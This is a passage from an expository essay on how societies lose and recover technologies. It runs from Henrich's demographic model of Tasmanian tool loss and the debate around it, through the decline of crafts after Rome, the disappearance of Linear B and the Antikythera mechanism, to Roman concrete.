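3. Everyone in the next generation copies that best person, imperfectly. The commonest result is a skill α below the teacher's. The long tail pulls the average up by 0.577β, so the average copy falls short by α − 0.577β. (The figure 0.577 is Euler's constant, which Henrich writes as ε.)
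4. The average skill rises by what learners gain from choosing the best teacher and falls by what they lose in copying.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore:

change = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves only when this is above zero, which happens when the number of learners exceeds a threshold:

*N\** = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. It is high when copies usually fall far short of the original or when learners all make the same mistakes. Varied mistakes help because a few turn out to be improvements.

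For each of four levels of difficulty, the table gives the threshold and the change per generation (in multiples of β) at two population sizes.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

With 4,000 learners, people keep improving a skill of difficulty 7 and very slowly lose one of difficulty 9. But Henrich counted only 800 learners on an island of 4,000 people. He assumed that men and women learned different skills and left out children, which reduced the number to 1,000, and then left out older people, who seldom take up new practices. With 800 learners, people only just keep the skill of difficulty 7 and lose the skill of difficulty 9 much faster.

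This is how the model explains why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared on the same island. Before the sea rose, the Tasmanians belonged to a network of people that stretched into southern Australia. Isolation reduced the number of people they could learn from, and skills whose thresholds lay between the old number and the new one began to decay. Henrich expected the decay to stop once people settled on simpler techniques that were easier to copy.

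Henrich's model also explains why nobody brought the techniques back. A small population can lose a technique by chance, for example if the few people who know it have no pupils. Independent reinvention usually prevents a useful technique from being lost permanently, because it can spread again. In the model, reinvention does not help, because the next generation copies the inventor badly and there are too few learners for any of them to match the inventor's skill. An invention could therefore occur many times without leaving a trace that archaeologists could find.

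The slowness of the decline is harder to explain. If skill falls by 1.7β in each generation, a technique should be unrecognisable within a few centuries, but bone tools at Rocky Cape dwindled over more than three thousand years. The model can fit such a slow decline only if the skill was very close to its threshold, or if copying became easier as the tools became cruder.

### Whether the tools suited the island

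Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up techniques for good reasons. One suggested that grease and ochre protected people better than clothing as the climate cooled, and another that seals and seabirds were a better source of food than fish. Dwight Read made the fullest case of this kind in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), arguing that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs and that learning a difficult skill takes time that people could spend on something else. In his view, skills disappear because people change how they get food or adopt other technology, not because they run short of experts to imitate.

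Henrich's main answer is to compare the Tasmanians with people in similar places. Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, and its inhabitants also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. They had bows, several kinds of barbed spear, fishing nets, and bark canoes with proper paddles. Like the Tasmanians, they rubbed grease on themselves, but they also wore sewn capes and leggings. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

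In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), a reply to Read, Henrich measured the complexity of each society's food-getting tools. He sorted the tools into four classes (instruments, weapons, traps that someone has to watch and traps that work unattended), then added up the parts of the tool with the most parts in each class. Of the six measures of environment and way of life he tested, only a measure of temperature predicted the totals, and it accounted for half of the variation. Tasmania's predicted score, based on its temperature, was 27.4, but its actual score was 7.

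The Tiwi, another isolated people, lived on two islands off northern Australia and believed that the mainland was the land of the dead. They also scored below the prediction, with 6 against the 14.6 expected from temperature. The people of Groote Eylandt, off the same coast, had stayed in contact with the mainland and scored about as expected. The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, scored well above the prediction. Henrich suggested that they might have had contact with Asia, since Chinese, Japanese and Arab writers had mentioned them, but he admitted that this was "not much to go on".

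These figures are good evidence that climate does not explain the Tasmanian toolkit, but weaker evidence that isolation does. Anyone who already knows which islanders had few tools can usually find something in their history that seems to show isolation, or something in the history of the others that seems to show contact.

Read and Henrich also disagree about how people decide what to learn. Read assumes that learners can weigh the effort of mastering a skill against its benefits. Henrich asked how a young Tasmanian could know how much effort it would take to learn to throw a boomerang if nobody on the island had one. To find out, a person would have to start learning and give up partway, and archaeologists have not found the half-finished bone tools that many such attempts would leave. If learners instead judge a skill by how well its practitioners do, they again depend on other people,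 so the number of other people matters.

### Who copies whom, and what counts as complex

Krist Vaesen, of Eindhoven University of Technology, tested how far Henrich's result depended on its assumptions, starting with the Gumbel distribution. In his reply to Read, Henrich had imagined an archery grandmaster who scores 150 and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. In this example α is 120, β is 20 and the difficulty is 6. By Henrich's formula the best novice should score about 180, so the craft would improve. With only ten novices, the best would score about 88, and the craft would collapse.

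These results depend on the long tail. If the novices' scores followed a normal distribution, the bell curve, with the same average and variation, the best of 1,000 would score only about 125, and it would take roughly 50,000 novices to produce one as good as the grandmaster. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, doubted that the differences among adult archers, who teach the next generation, are as extreme as a Gumbel distribution implies. He found that small populations still lost skills under the normal distribution, but the effect was weaker. When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the copying loss that a population can offset drops by a sixth under Henrich's assumption and by about a tenth under the normal one.

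The assumption that everybody copies the best person proved more important. Henrich agreed that it was unrealistic but called it conservative, because a small population that loses skills even when every learner finds the best teacher will lose them more easily when learners choose badly. Vaesen accepted this argument in 2012. In 2016, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues took the objection further in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They cited studies of small societies in which children learn mostly from their parents, and pointed out that if people copy only their parents, population size makes no difference.

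Both arguments are right, because they answer different questions. Henrich's assumption is safe for showing that a skill can be lost, but not for showing that isolation caused the loss. If everyone copied a parent and copies were usually worse, large populations would lose the skill as fast as small ones.

Henrich had considered a mixture in which a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. His formula multiplies the whole change by *p*, which leaves the threshold where it was but assumes that copying a parent is free of error on average. If children make the same mistakes with a parent as with anyone else, the change becomes −α + β(0.577 + *p* ln *N*), and the threshold rises steeply as *p* falls. A skill of difficulty 3 needs 11 learners if they all copy the best person, about 130 if half of them do and about 16,000 if a quarter do. Population would then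 matter even more than Henrich claimed, but it would be hard to explain how small societies anywhere kept their nets and canoes. Many learners probably start with a parent and improve by watching others, as some of the studies that Vaesen and colleagues cite suggest.

They also object on archaeological grounds. Bone points, they argue, are the only things that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mining ochre, piercing shells for necklaces and performing long songs and dances, and most of these skills are harder to learn. If isolation destroyed the hardest skills first, as in Henrich's model, the Tasmanians should have lost these before they lost bone points.

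How damaging this is depends on what the bone tools were for. If people used them to sew fitted clothes, the skill that disappeared was tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled along. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure α and β by experiment, but nobody has done so for any of these crafts, so both sides rank the skills by judgement.

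Vaesen and colleagues also question whether declining skill would make people give up a technique. Suppose villagers who catch 100 fish a day with nets lose some of their best net-makers to a disease and now catch 90. They may keep using nets because there are fewer people to feed, or they may practise more, store more food or trade with their neighbours. Henrich's explanation works only if they switch to a simpler technique, such as a hand line, which is just one possibility.

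### Comparing toolkits

Researchers can test the general claim without settling the Tasmanian dispute, by checking whether larger populations have more tools or more complicated ones. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, 2010) counted the kinds of fishing and other marine foraging tools in ten island societies and compared the counts with population around early European contact. The smallest society, Malekula, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and the largest, Hawaii, had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds.

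Across the ten societies, each doubling of population goes with about seven more kinds of tool. The slope barely changes without Hawaii, whose much larger population could have produced this result alone. But population then accounts for less than half of the variation, compared with nearly three-quarters when Hawaii is included. There are also large exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had 8,000 people and frequent contact with their neighbours but only 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500 people. Read (2012) argued that the Oceanic data do not support Henrich's model at all.

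*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding groups, with larger groups having more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Results for hunter-gatherers have mostly not shown this pattern. A companion study of hunter-gatherers in western North America found that toolkits were richer where the risk of failing to find food was higher, perhaps because specialised tools make failure less likely.

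Vaesen and colleagues reviewed eight studies that compared population with at least one other explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and the study of farmers and herders, supported the population hypothesis. Four of the other six found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk. Even the two supporting studies did not account for specialisation. Larger societies usually have more full-time craftsmen, who get more practice and can master harder techniques. This would produce a correlation between population and tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect.

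Henrich defends his hypothesis by arguing that most tests measure the wrong thing. His *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which can differ greatly from the number in one language group. Scattered bands in the Kalahari share techniques over a huge area, while a crowded small island may have very few learners. The data Read used for Tasmania covered only two groups, about a quarter of the islanders. Henrich's objection is fair, and it could explain why the hypothesis does better among farmers, who move less and are easier to count. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because nobody has a direct measure of *N* for most of these societies. So far, the studies suggest that population is one influence among several, and probably not the strongest for hunter-gatherers.

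### Groups in the laboratory

Researchers can set the group size, *N*, in an experiment, so its value is known. Maxime Derex and three colleagues reported the best-known such experiment in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). They put players into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen for a computer game and showed everyone how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. On each turn, players chose which to make, earned points for its quality and could study what others in their group had done. Larger groups improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep making both. Knowledge of how to make the net deteriorated most in small groups.

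Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues then used chains of learners, in which each generation taught the next. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), people learned to copy a picture with image-editing software, either from one member of the previous generation or from five. After ten generations, the least skilled people in the chain with five teachers did better than the most skilled in the chain with one. In a second experiment, people learned to tie complicated knots, with expert instruction for the first generation. Skill declined in both chains, but less in the one with five teachers.

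A larger experiment with paper aeroplanes found the opposite. Nicolas Fay and three colleagues, in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), let 543 people study the planes of one, two or four members of the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations only when learners saw one earlier plane. Learners who saw more planes had better ones to choose from, but they may have had too much to remember and been worse at picking the best to copy. Henrich's formula assumes that learners always find the best teacher, however many there are.

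The experiments show that the mechanism works when the task is hard and learners can tell who is good at it. They are weaker evidence about whether it works at the scale of an island. Because the formula is logarithmic, the benefit of extra learners depends on the ratio by which the group grows, so going from two players to sixteen helps as much as going from 1,000 learners to 8,000. Researchers can make that change in a laboratory in an afternoon, but a real population may need thousands of years to grow that much, and many other things change in that time.

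### How the effect changes with size, and new evidence

Theorists disagree about how much population matters once it is large. In Henrich's model the benefit tapers off as numbers grow. Adam Powell and two colleagues adapted the model in 2009 to explain the spread of ornaments and more elaborate tools during the last ice age. When Vaesen re-ran their version, the benefit almost stopped above about 250 people. Neither result supports a claim like the economist Michael Kremer's, which tied the pace of invention to the size of the world's population. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate groups that combine one another's inventions when people move between them. In that model, by contrast, a small change in population can have a disproportionate effect on the number of techniques.

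*Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025) describes a model in which people invent things at a constant rate and learn from one another at random, and no invention is more useful than another. Even if the population never shrinks, the stock of accumulated inventions can repeatedly grow slowly and then fall suddenly.

In the newest archaeological test, *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026) collected 2,083 radiocarbon dates from Colombia and used the number of dated remains in each period as a rough guide to human activity. They estimate that activity began to grow about thirteen times faster around 3,600 years ago. Metalworking and raised fields, which keep crops above flood water, appear at about that time. They interpret this as a connected population passing the threshold above which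 new techniques arrive in clusters.

The evidence for the cluster consists of only seven dates for metalworking and four for raised fields, and the method began from the assumption that the change came about 3,500 years ago, give or take a few centuries. Fajardo and colleagues also think that metalworkers there probably learned from the Andes to the south. People in Colombia were tending useful plants by about 11,700 years ago and making pottery by about 6,800 years ago, when activity was low and barely growing. If those dates are right, small and scattered populations took up demanding techniques thousands of years before the supposed threshold. Fajardo and colleagues suggest that techniques spread slowly below it but did not always disappear.

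### The Polar Inuit and other recoveries

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, a group of a few hundred people at most, lost several techniques after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows or pronged fishing spears, and they stopped building the long entrance passages that kept heat inside their snow houses. Without kayaks and bows they had trouble hunting, and the population shrank. In about 1862 a small party of Inuit from the Baffin Island area reached them and taught them the techniques again. Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe the case in *The Cultural Niche* (2011).

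Part of the story comes from what old people told the explorer Knud Rasmussen early in the twentieth century. They said that the young had not known how to build kayaks and had buried the old kayaks with their owners. The dates and the role of the disease are therefore less certain than the loss.

The Polar Inuit case is stronger evidence of loss than Tasmania's in one important respect. The Polar Inuit evidently still needed kayaks, because they took them up again as soon as somebody showed them how. But the case does not confirm Henrich's formula, in which skill declines gradually over many generations of imperfect copying. The Polar Inuit lost the skill within a single generation, because the people who had it died before they could teach it. A larger group would have been safer mainly because some of its experts would probably have survived.

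Henrich cites similar cases from the Pacific that the psychiatrist and anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had collected by 1912. The people of the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by Rivers's time they had only flimsy bamboo craft, which were useless for fishing. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had also lost the skill of making canoes but were slowly relearning it by the mid-nineteenth century. Wood was available in both places, and it is hard to believe that islanders had no use for a good canoe. Rivers recorded too little to show whether the skill declined gradually or died with a few craftsmen.

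In all these cases other people still had the techniques. The two recoveries, in Greenland and the Banks Islands, took decades, whereas the loss in Tasmania lasted thousands of years. The number of people who practise and teach a skill matters more than the size of the society. Even in a large society, many people may depend on a skill that only a few specialists have. Specialisation gives each craftsman more practice, as Vaesen and colleagues point out, but it leaves fewer people for the next generation to learn from. A city can support crafts too difficult for a band of hunters, as long as its specialists keep their customers and apprentices.

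## Loss when trade, cities and specialist crafts break down

A full-time potter has to sell enough pots to live on, and needs people to supply fuel, people to carry the pots to market, and a young person willing to spend years learning the trade. If customers become too poor to buy, or the roads too dangerous, the potter may struggle on or go back to farming, but few families will send a child to learn a trade that no longer pays. The technique is lost when the last trained potters die. In Henrich's model, skills decline because learners copy badly, but here the last master may be as skilled as any before and have no pupils.

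Losses of this kind can spread. A tiler who goes out of business no longer pays the carter, so the carter buys fewer shoes and the shoemaker buys fewer pots. Seemingly unrelated crafts can therefore disappear within a few decades of one another.

### A model of forgotten techniques

Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008), in *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times*, turned this reasoning into an economic model of a farming society.

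1. The society has a fixed amount of land, *K*, and *L* workers, who make *N* intermediate goods, such as bricks or nails. Each good needs its own technique, and up to a point, spreading the same workers over more goods raises output.
2. Each technique has a fixed cost, such as building a kiln, however little its owner sells. The cost per technique is δ*N*, so it rises with the number of techniques in use.
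3. Total output, after these costs, is *K*^(1−α) × *N*^(1−α) × *L*^α − δ*N*². The number α lies between 0 and one half and measures how much extra labour adds.
4. A technique pays only if there are enough customers to cover its fixed cost. On a given amount of land, the number of techniques that pay is proportional to *L*^(α/(1+α)), so it falls when the population falls.
5. People pass on only the techniques they use. If nobody uses a technique for one generation, nobody in the next generation knows it. People discover or rediscover techniques at a slow, steady rate.
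6. The population grows when output rises and shrinks when output falls.

Suppose that α is one third and an epidemic kills half the population. The number of profitable techniques falls to 84 per cent of what it was, and nobody learns the rest. The land is as good as before, so the population grows again, but with fewer techniques it can reach only about 91 per cent of its old size. People then have to regain the missing techniques gradually. If the number of techniques grows by 1 per cent in each generation, full recovery takes about 17 generations, or more than four centuries. If it grows by 5 per cent, recovery takes less than four generations.

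The long delay depends on assuming that one idle generation destroys a technique. Aiyar and colleagues think this was roughly true before printing and widespread schooling, when most technical knowledge was held only by the people who practised it. If craftsmen had left usable instructions, or if neighbours still practised the technique, a society could take it up again as soon as its customers returned.

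The model explains why losses last a long time better than it explains their size. Because α is below one half, halving the population on the same land never removes more than about a fifth of the techniques, and Britain seems to have lost far more than that after Roman rule ended. The model also treats all techniques as equally expensive to set up, whereas a pottery with several kilns needs many more customers than a person spinning wool at home. A society can also lose customers without a fall in population, if people become poorer or traders can no longer reach them.

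Aiyar and colleagues think that Easter Island fits their model better than Europe does, because Europeans could always learn from outsiders. Estimates of the island's peak population range from 7,000 to 20,000. Visitors estimated 3,000 people in 1722 and 2,000 in 1774, and only 111 islanders were left in 1872. In 1722 the islanders had only leaky canoes. As the population fell, they lost most of their knowledge of how to move and raise their stone statues, and the ability to read their script.

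But this is weak evidence for the model. People who have run out of large trees build poor canoes even if they remember how to build good ones. Archaeologists and geneticists have since disputed that the population collapsed before Europeans arrived. The script may have been invented only after a Spanish visit in 1770, and slave raids and disease in the 1860s killed most of the people who could read it. Its loss resembles the Polar Inuit's loss of kayaks, whose makers died before they could teach anyone, more than the loss of a craft that ran out of customers.

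### Pots, tiles and coins after Rome

The western Roman Empire is a better test, because it had many specialised crafts and archaeologists can follow some of them closely. Pottery provides the fullest evidence, since it breaks easily but hardly ever decays. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005) considers Roman pottery remarkable for its quality, its quantity and how widely it spread, reaching the poor as well as the rich. He thinks western Europe did not see this combination again until perhaps the fourteenth century, some 800 years later.

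Britain, which Roman officials stopped governing in about 410, had the most severe losses. According to Ward-Perkins in *A Return to Prehistory?*, the potter's wheel disappeared there in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. Builders also stopped using mortared stone and brick. Ward-Perkins concedes that people might have given up stone buildings because they no longer wanted to live in a Roman style, but the wheel was a quick way to make thin-walled pots and had no such cultural meaning. He argues that it disappeared because too few customers remained to support any specialist potter, which he admits is "hard to credit".

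In the early seventh century, mourners buried an East Anglian ruler in a ship at Sutton Hoo, with silver dishes from the eastern Mediterranean and gold jewellery superbly made in Britain. The grave also contained a plain wheel-made pottery bottle, probably an expensive import, though a Roman peasant would have thought it ordinary. Craftsmen could still do very fine work for the few people who could pay for it, so a general decline in skill does not explain why such pots had become rare. The trades that vanished were those that had sold cheap, good-quality goods in bulk.

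Ward-Perkins argues that Britain's economy fell below its pre-Roman level. In the late Iron Age, southern Britain had regional potteries, silver coins, coastal trading settlements and imported wine. It did not have all of these again until about 700, when potters at Ipswich started the first large industry making wheel-turned pots in Anglo-Saxon England.

In Roman times even modest farm sheds had tiled roofs, and this did not happen again for several centuries, according to *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilisation 3* (2006), a blog review of Ward-Perkins's book. Coins also became much scarcer in the late fifth century. The shortage of coins probably did more damage than the loss of any one craft, because coins allow strangers to trade, and a potter who can sell only to people he knows has a very small market.

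Elsewhere in the west the decline was less complete, and techniques lasted longest where some trade and some towns survived. Ward-Perkins reports that potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland continued to make practical wheel-turned pots through the fifth, sixth and seventh centuries. North African potters kept exporting tableware until the second half of the seventh century, but to fewer and fewer places. By then the standard vessel in northern Italy was a simple round cooking pot, whereas Roman cooks had used jugs, casseroles, mixing bowls and many other vessels.

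Aiyar and colleagues add fired brick, which builders north of the Alps apparently stopped using in the fifth century and started using again in the first half of the twelfth. They connect this with a fall of nearly half in Europe's population and with slower construction. Roman builders finished the Baths of Caracalla in five years, from 211 to 216, while medieval cathedrals of similar size often took 50 to 100 years. The comparison is not quite fair, because an emperor could pay for everything at once, while a bishop had to raise money over generations.

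Fired brick, like the potter's wheel, was lost only locally, since Italian builders never stopped using it. Northern Europeans learned from people further south and so recovered most of what they had lost. Hydraulic cement, which sets under water, is a harder case, because its makers relied on know-how that was difficult to write down.

### The case for continuity

Many historians describe the end of the western empire more gently. In *The End of The Roman Empire*, Ward-Perkins summarises the view he opposes, that the Romans peacefully took in the barbarians as defenders of the empire and that Roman culture quietly changed into something new. World Archaeology's review of his book *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* quotes his complaint that some of these accounts resemble "a tea party at the Roman vicarage".

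The two sides mostly study different things. Peter Brown, the best-known historian of the transition, has written chiefly about religion and culture, where much did continue. A bishop could still preach in Latin in a town where nobody made roof tiles any more. The narrower disagreement about techniques is over whether pottery is a fair guide to other crafts. People can eat from wooden bowls and store food in leather or baskets, which rarely survive in the ground.

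Metalworking gives some reason for doubt. Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025), in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, measured metal pollution in river sediment 500 metres from a Roman town in Yorkshire. Iron production and working declined only slightly in the early fifth century and then grew until the middle of the sixth. Metalworkers apparently still burned coal, as in Roman times. Production of every metal then fell, perhaps because of plague, and iron recovered in the early seventh century. Loveluck and colleagues conclude that the economy did not collapse completely and that "islands" of metalworkers survived.

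Their dating is loose before about 1100. They excluded one inconsistent radiocarbon date, from almost exactly the depth they assign to the early sixth century. If that layer is a century or two older than they think, some of the growth happened under Roman rule. But the result is plausible, because even poor farmers need iron knives and tools. A village smith could probably keep enough customers to train a successor when a large pottery could not.

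Most of the eastern empire kept its cities, taxes and trade through the fifth and sixth centuries, and with them its crafts. Between 532 and 537, builders in Constantinople built Hagia Sophia, mostly in brick and mortar, about as quickly as the Baths of Caracalla had been built. After part of the dome fell in 558, builders rebuilt it. The east had its own severe contraction in the seventh century, during the wars with Persia and the Arab conquests. But people there and in the Islamic world preserved much of the Greek medicine that western doctors had lost, and western Europeans later recovered it through writers such as Avicenna and Averroes.

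### Lead in Greenland ice

Historians have no output figures for the ancient economy, but lead pollution is a partial substitute. Romans extracted most of their silver from lead ore. Smelting the ore at about 1,200 °C released lead into the air, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland, where it fell with the snow and stayed in the ice.

Early estimates of European lead emissions relied on 18 ice samples to cover 1,900 years. For *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018), McConnell, Wilson and colleagues took more than 21,000 measurements from a single core and dated them to within a year or two by counting annual layers. They found that emissions were nearly four times as high at the height of the Roman Empire, in the first and second centuries, as in the last decades of the Republic. Emissions plunged when the Antonine plague,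 probably smallpox, arrived in 165. During the political crisis of the third century they fell to their lowest level since about 900 BC, and they remained low for more than 500 years.

McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019) later studied 13 cores from Greenland and the Russian Arctic in *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*. They found that lead pollution rose four- to sixfold between about 740 and 785. It then exceeded the Roman peak for a sustained period for the first time, nearly six centuries after the plague. Much of it probably came from Melle in western France, where Frankish kings minted silver, and from Derbyshire.

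These studies measure production, which can fall a long way while people still know how to smelt. The dates also differ from those for pottery, since silver mining declined two centuries before the western empire broke up, when Italians were still using African tableware in large quantities. Mining declined partly because emperors cut the silver in their main coin to under 4 per cent, and the state later relied mainly on gold and copper. Miners at Melle were working by the early seventh century, and *Alpine ice-core evidence for the transformation of the European monetary system* (Loveluck, McCormick and colleagues, 2018) dates the return to silver coinage to between 640 and 670. The lead record therefore reflects demand for silver at least as closely as it reflects mining skill.

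The Greenland lead record also gives more weight to some places than others. Winds carry lead there two to five times more efficiently from Germany and northern Spain than from southern Spain. When the Romans abandoned their mines east of the Rhine in AD 9, emissions appeared to fall sharply, although these were only a few of many mines.

Longman, Ersek and Veres (2020), in *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*, combined 61 records from ice, lakes and peat bogs to try to correct for such biases. Lead pollution fell from about AD 200, most steeply around 425, and stayed low between 600 and 1000. The timing varied a good deal within Europe, and hardly any long records came from the south-east, so little can be concluded from them about the eastern empire. All these studies indicate a deep and long decline in western metal production, but none can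 show which techniques people forgot.

### Writing after the Mycenaean palaces

From about 1450 BC, Greek scribes wrote in Linear B, a script with nearly ninety signs for syllables and others for goods. Almost all the surviving texts are palace accounts. One tablet from Pylos, written in about 1180 BC, lists tripods and other vessels for ritual feasts. From the handwriting, scholars have identified only 45 scribes at Pylos and 66 at Knossos, in Crete.

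The palaces fell around 1200 BC, during a wave of destruction across the eastern Mediterranean, and Linear B disappeared with them. The next known writing from mainland Greece dates from the eighth century BC and uses an alphabet that Greeks had adapted from the Phoenicians. The scribes had in effect worked only for the palaces, and nobody else in Greece seems to have needed detailed records of goods such as sheep and oil. A craft that depends on one kind of employer can disappear without an epidemic, although the population of Greece probably fell too.

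Survivorship bias might exaggerate this gap. The clay tablets survived only because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them, and any later writing on skins or wood would have left no trace. But the Greeks took even the names of their letters from the Phoenicians, such as "alpha" and "beta", from the words for ox and house. They would have had little reason to adopt foreign signs if they could still write with their own.

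The loss of writing was local, since Egyptians, Phoenicians and others continued to write. Greek speakers in Cyprus were using a script related to Linear B by about 1000 BC and did so for centuries. Mainland Greeks regained writing by borrowing an alphabet, which was easier to learn than Linear B. It had about two dozen letters, so people could write without long training, and some of the earliest inscriptions are verses on drinking vessels. Linear B itself was forgotten everywhere, and nobody could read it until Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered it in 1952, more than three thousand years later.

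### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1901 divers recovered a corroded machine of bronze gears from a ship that had sunk near the Greek island of Antikythera in the first century BC. Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, count 82 fragments, including 30 gears, and estimate that a third of the original survives. X-ray scans showed that it predicted eclipses and reproduced the moon's uneven speed across the sky. According to its inscriptions, it also displayed the sun and the five planets known to the Greeks.

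Modelling the planets with gears took clever arithmetic. Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus goes through 720 cycles relative to the sun in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, so a gear train for that ratio would need a wheel with 1,151 teeth. The Greek designer used 289 cycles in 462 years, a ratio that differs by about three parts in a million. Since 289 is 17 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, small wheels could produce it.

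*Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* puts the starting date of the Antikythera mechanism's dials at 205 BC, though the machine may have been built at another time. Jones (2020), in *The Epoch Dates of the Antikythera Mechanism*, considers earlier attempts to date it from its lettering or calendar scale inconclusive, and refutes occasional claims that it is not ancient.

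No other surviving Greek or Roman device is comparable to the Antikythera mechanism. Mike Edmunds (2012), in *Before & After the Antikythera Mechanism*, found ancient references to similar machines spanning about 600 years, beginning with a lost book by Archimedes. Many of the writers only repeat stories about Archimedes, but at least four seem independent. Later geared devices were mostly simpler until the fourteenth century.

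| Date | Device | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 60 BC | Antikythera mechanism | Fragments of the machine |
| 400–600 | Byzantine sundial with a geared calendar | Four parts |
| About 1000 | Geared calendar by al-Biruni, a scholar from central Asia | Written design |
| 1221–22 | Geared astrolabe from Isfahan, in Persia | Complete instrument |
| Before 1336 | Astronomical clock by Richard of Wallingford, abbot of St Albans | Manuscript |
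| 1364 | Astronomical clock by Giovanni de Dondi, in Padua | Detailed manuscript |

The Science Museum's *Byzantine sundial-calendar* is the second oldest known geared device of its kind, though it is much simpler than the Antikythera mechanism. Al-Biruni's design is similar to the sundial-calendar, which suggests that Islamic instrument-makers inherited a tradition that Byzantine makers had kept alive. People melt down old bronze, and the Antikythera mechanism survived only because it was at the bottom of the sea, so the gap between surviving objects makes the gap in the craft look larger than it was.

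Gear-making was therefore never lost, but the ability to design a machine that showed the planets probably did disappear everywhere. If nobody built one after the shipwreck, the gap before the fourteenth-century clocks was nearly 1,400 years. The poet Nonnus described such a machine in the fifth century AD. If one existed then, the gap was about 900 years, but Edmunds suspects that Nonnus relied on hearsay.

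Edmunds considers religious hostility to astrology as a reason for the gap, but thinks it may be overstated and that people may just have neglected the possibilities. The small number of buyers probably also mattered. He estimates that the moon pointer could be wrong by as much as 20 degrees, so the machine was better suited to display than to calculation. Astronomers who wanted accurate positions could use written tables, which left makers dependent on a few rich people who enjoyed such things.

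Edmunds thinks the burst of European invention after about 1300 followed the arrival of Arabic sources through Spain. European clockmakers therefore probably borrowed the basic gearing, but had to work out planetary displays largely for themselves, since there is no sign that any of them had seen a Greek machine. The mechanical escapement, which lets a falling weight drive a clock at a steady rate, appeared in about 1280, and monasteries, cathedrals and towns soon wanted clocks. A craftsman who could cut gears now had regular work and a reason to take apprentices.

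## Loss of know-how that was never fully written down

A craft can decline even when it has customers and apprentices, if the apprentices don't learn what makes it work. People who write down a recipe record the steps they think matter, and they write for readers who already know the trade, so they leave out much that any practitioner of the time could have supplied.

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes definitions by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and so store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. A potter who can feel when clay is ready for the wheel has tacit knowledge, which an apprentice can acquire by working beside her for a few years.

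Makers may also depend on something that none of them knows about. For example, a beer may owe its taste to minerals in the brewery's well. If the brewery moves to another town, the same brewers can follow the same recipe and produce a different beer without knowing why. Strictly speaking, this is not tacit knowledge, because nobody has it. A good master can pass on a feel for clay, but people can keep the benefit of an unknown ingredient only by using the same supplies or finding out what is in them.

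### Roman concrete

Roman builders made concrete by setting rubble in a mortar of lime and volcanic ash. They burned limestone to make quicklime (calcium oxide), which reacts with water to form slaked lime (calcium hydroxide) and gives off heat. The lime then reacts with the ash to form a binder that hardens even under water. The architect Vitruvius described the materials in about 25 BC and specified two parts of ash to one of slaked lime for harbour works. Pliny the Elder also wrote about the materials in the following century.

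In October 2004 three researchers built an eight-cubic-metre block in the sea at Brindisi to test Vitruvius's recipe for concrete. They followed the recipe in the lower part of the block and raised the ash to 2.7 parts in the upper part. *A Comparison of the Chemical and Engineering Characteristics of Ancient Roman Hydraulic Concrete* (Gotti, Oleson and colleagues, 2008) compares cores from the block with cores from a Roman pier at Santa Liberata, on the Italian coast, which probably dates from the first century BC. After a year the modern concrete could bear 4.5 megapascals in the upper part and 5.6 in the lower, compared with 7.5 to 8.5 for the Roman concrete.

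The Roman concrete had hardened for two thousand years, so the gap doesn't mean the recipe was defective. The composition is more informative. Calcium oxide made up 12.2 per cent of the Roman mortar, 12.7 per cent of the mortar with extra ash and 18.6 per cent of the mortar that followed Vitruvius, so the builders at Santa Liberata probably used more ash than he advised. But the evidence comes from one pier and a handful of specimens, and builders elsewhere may have kept to his figure.

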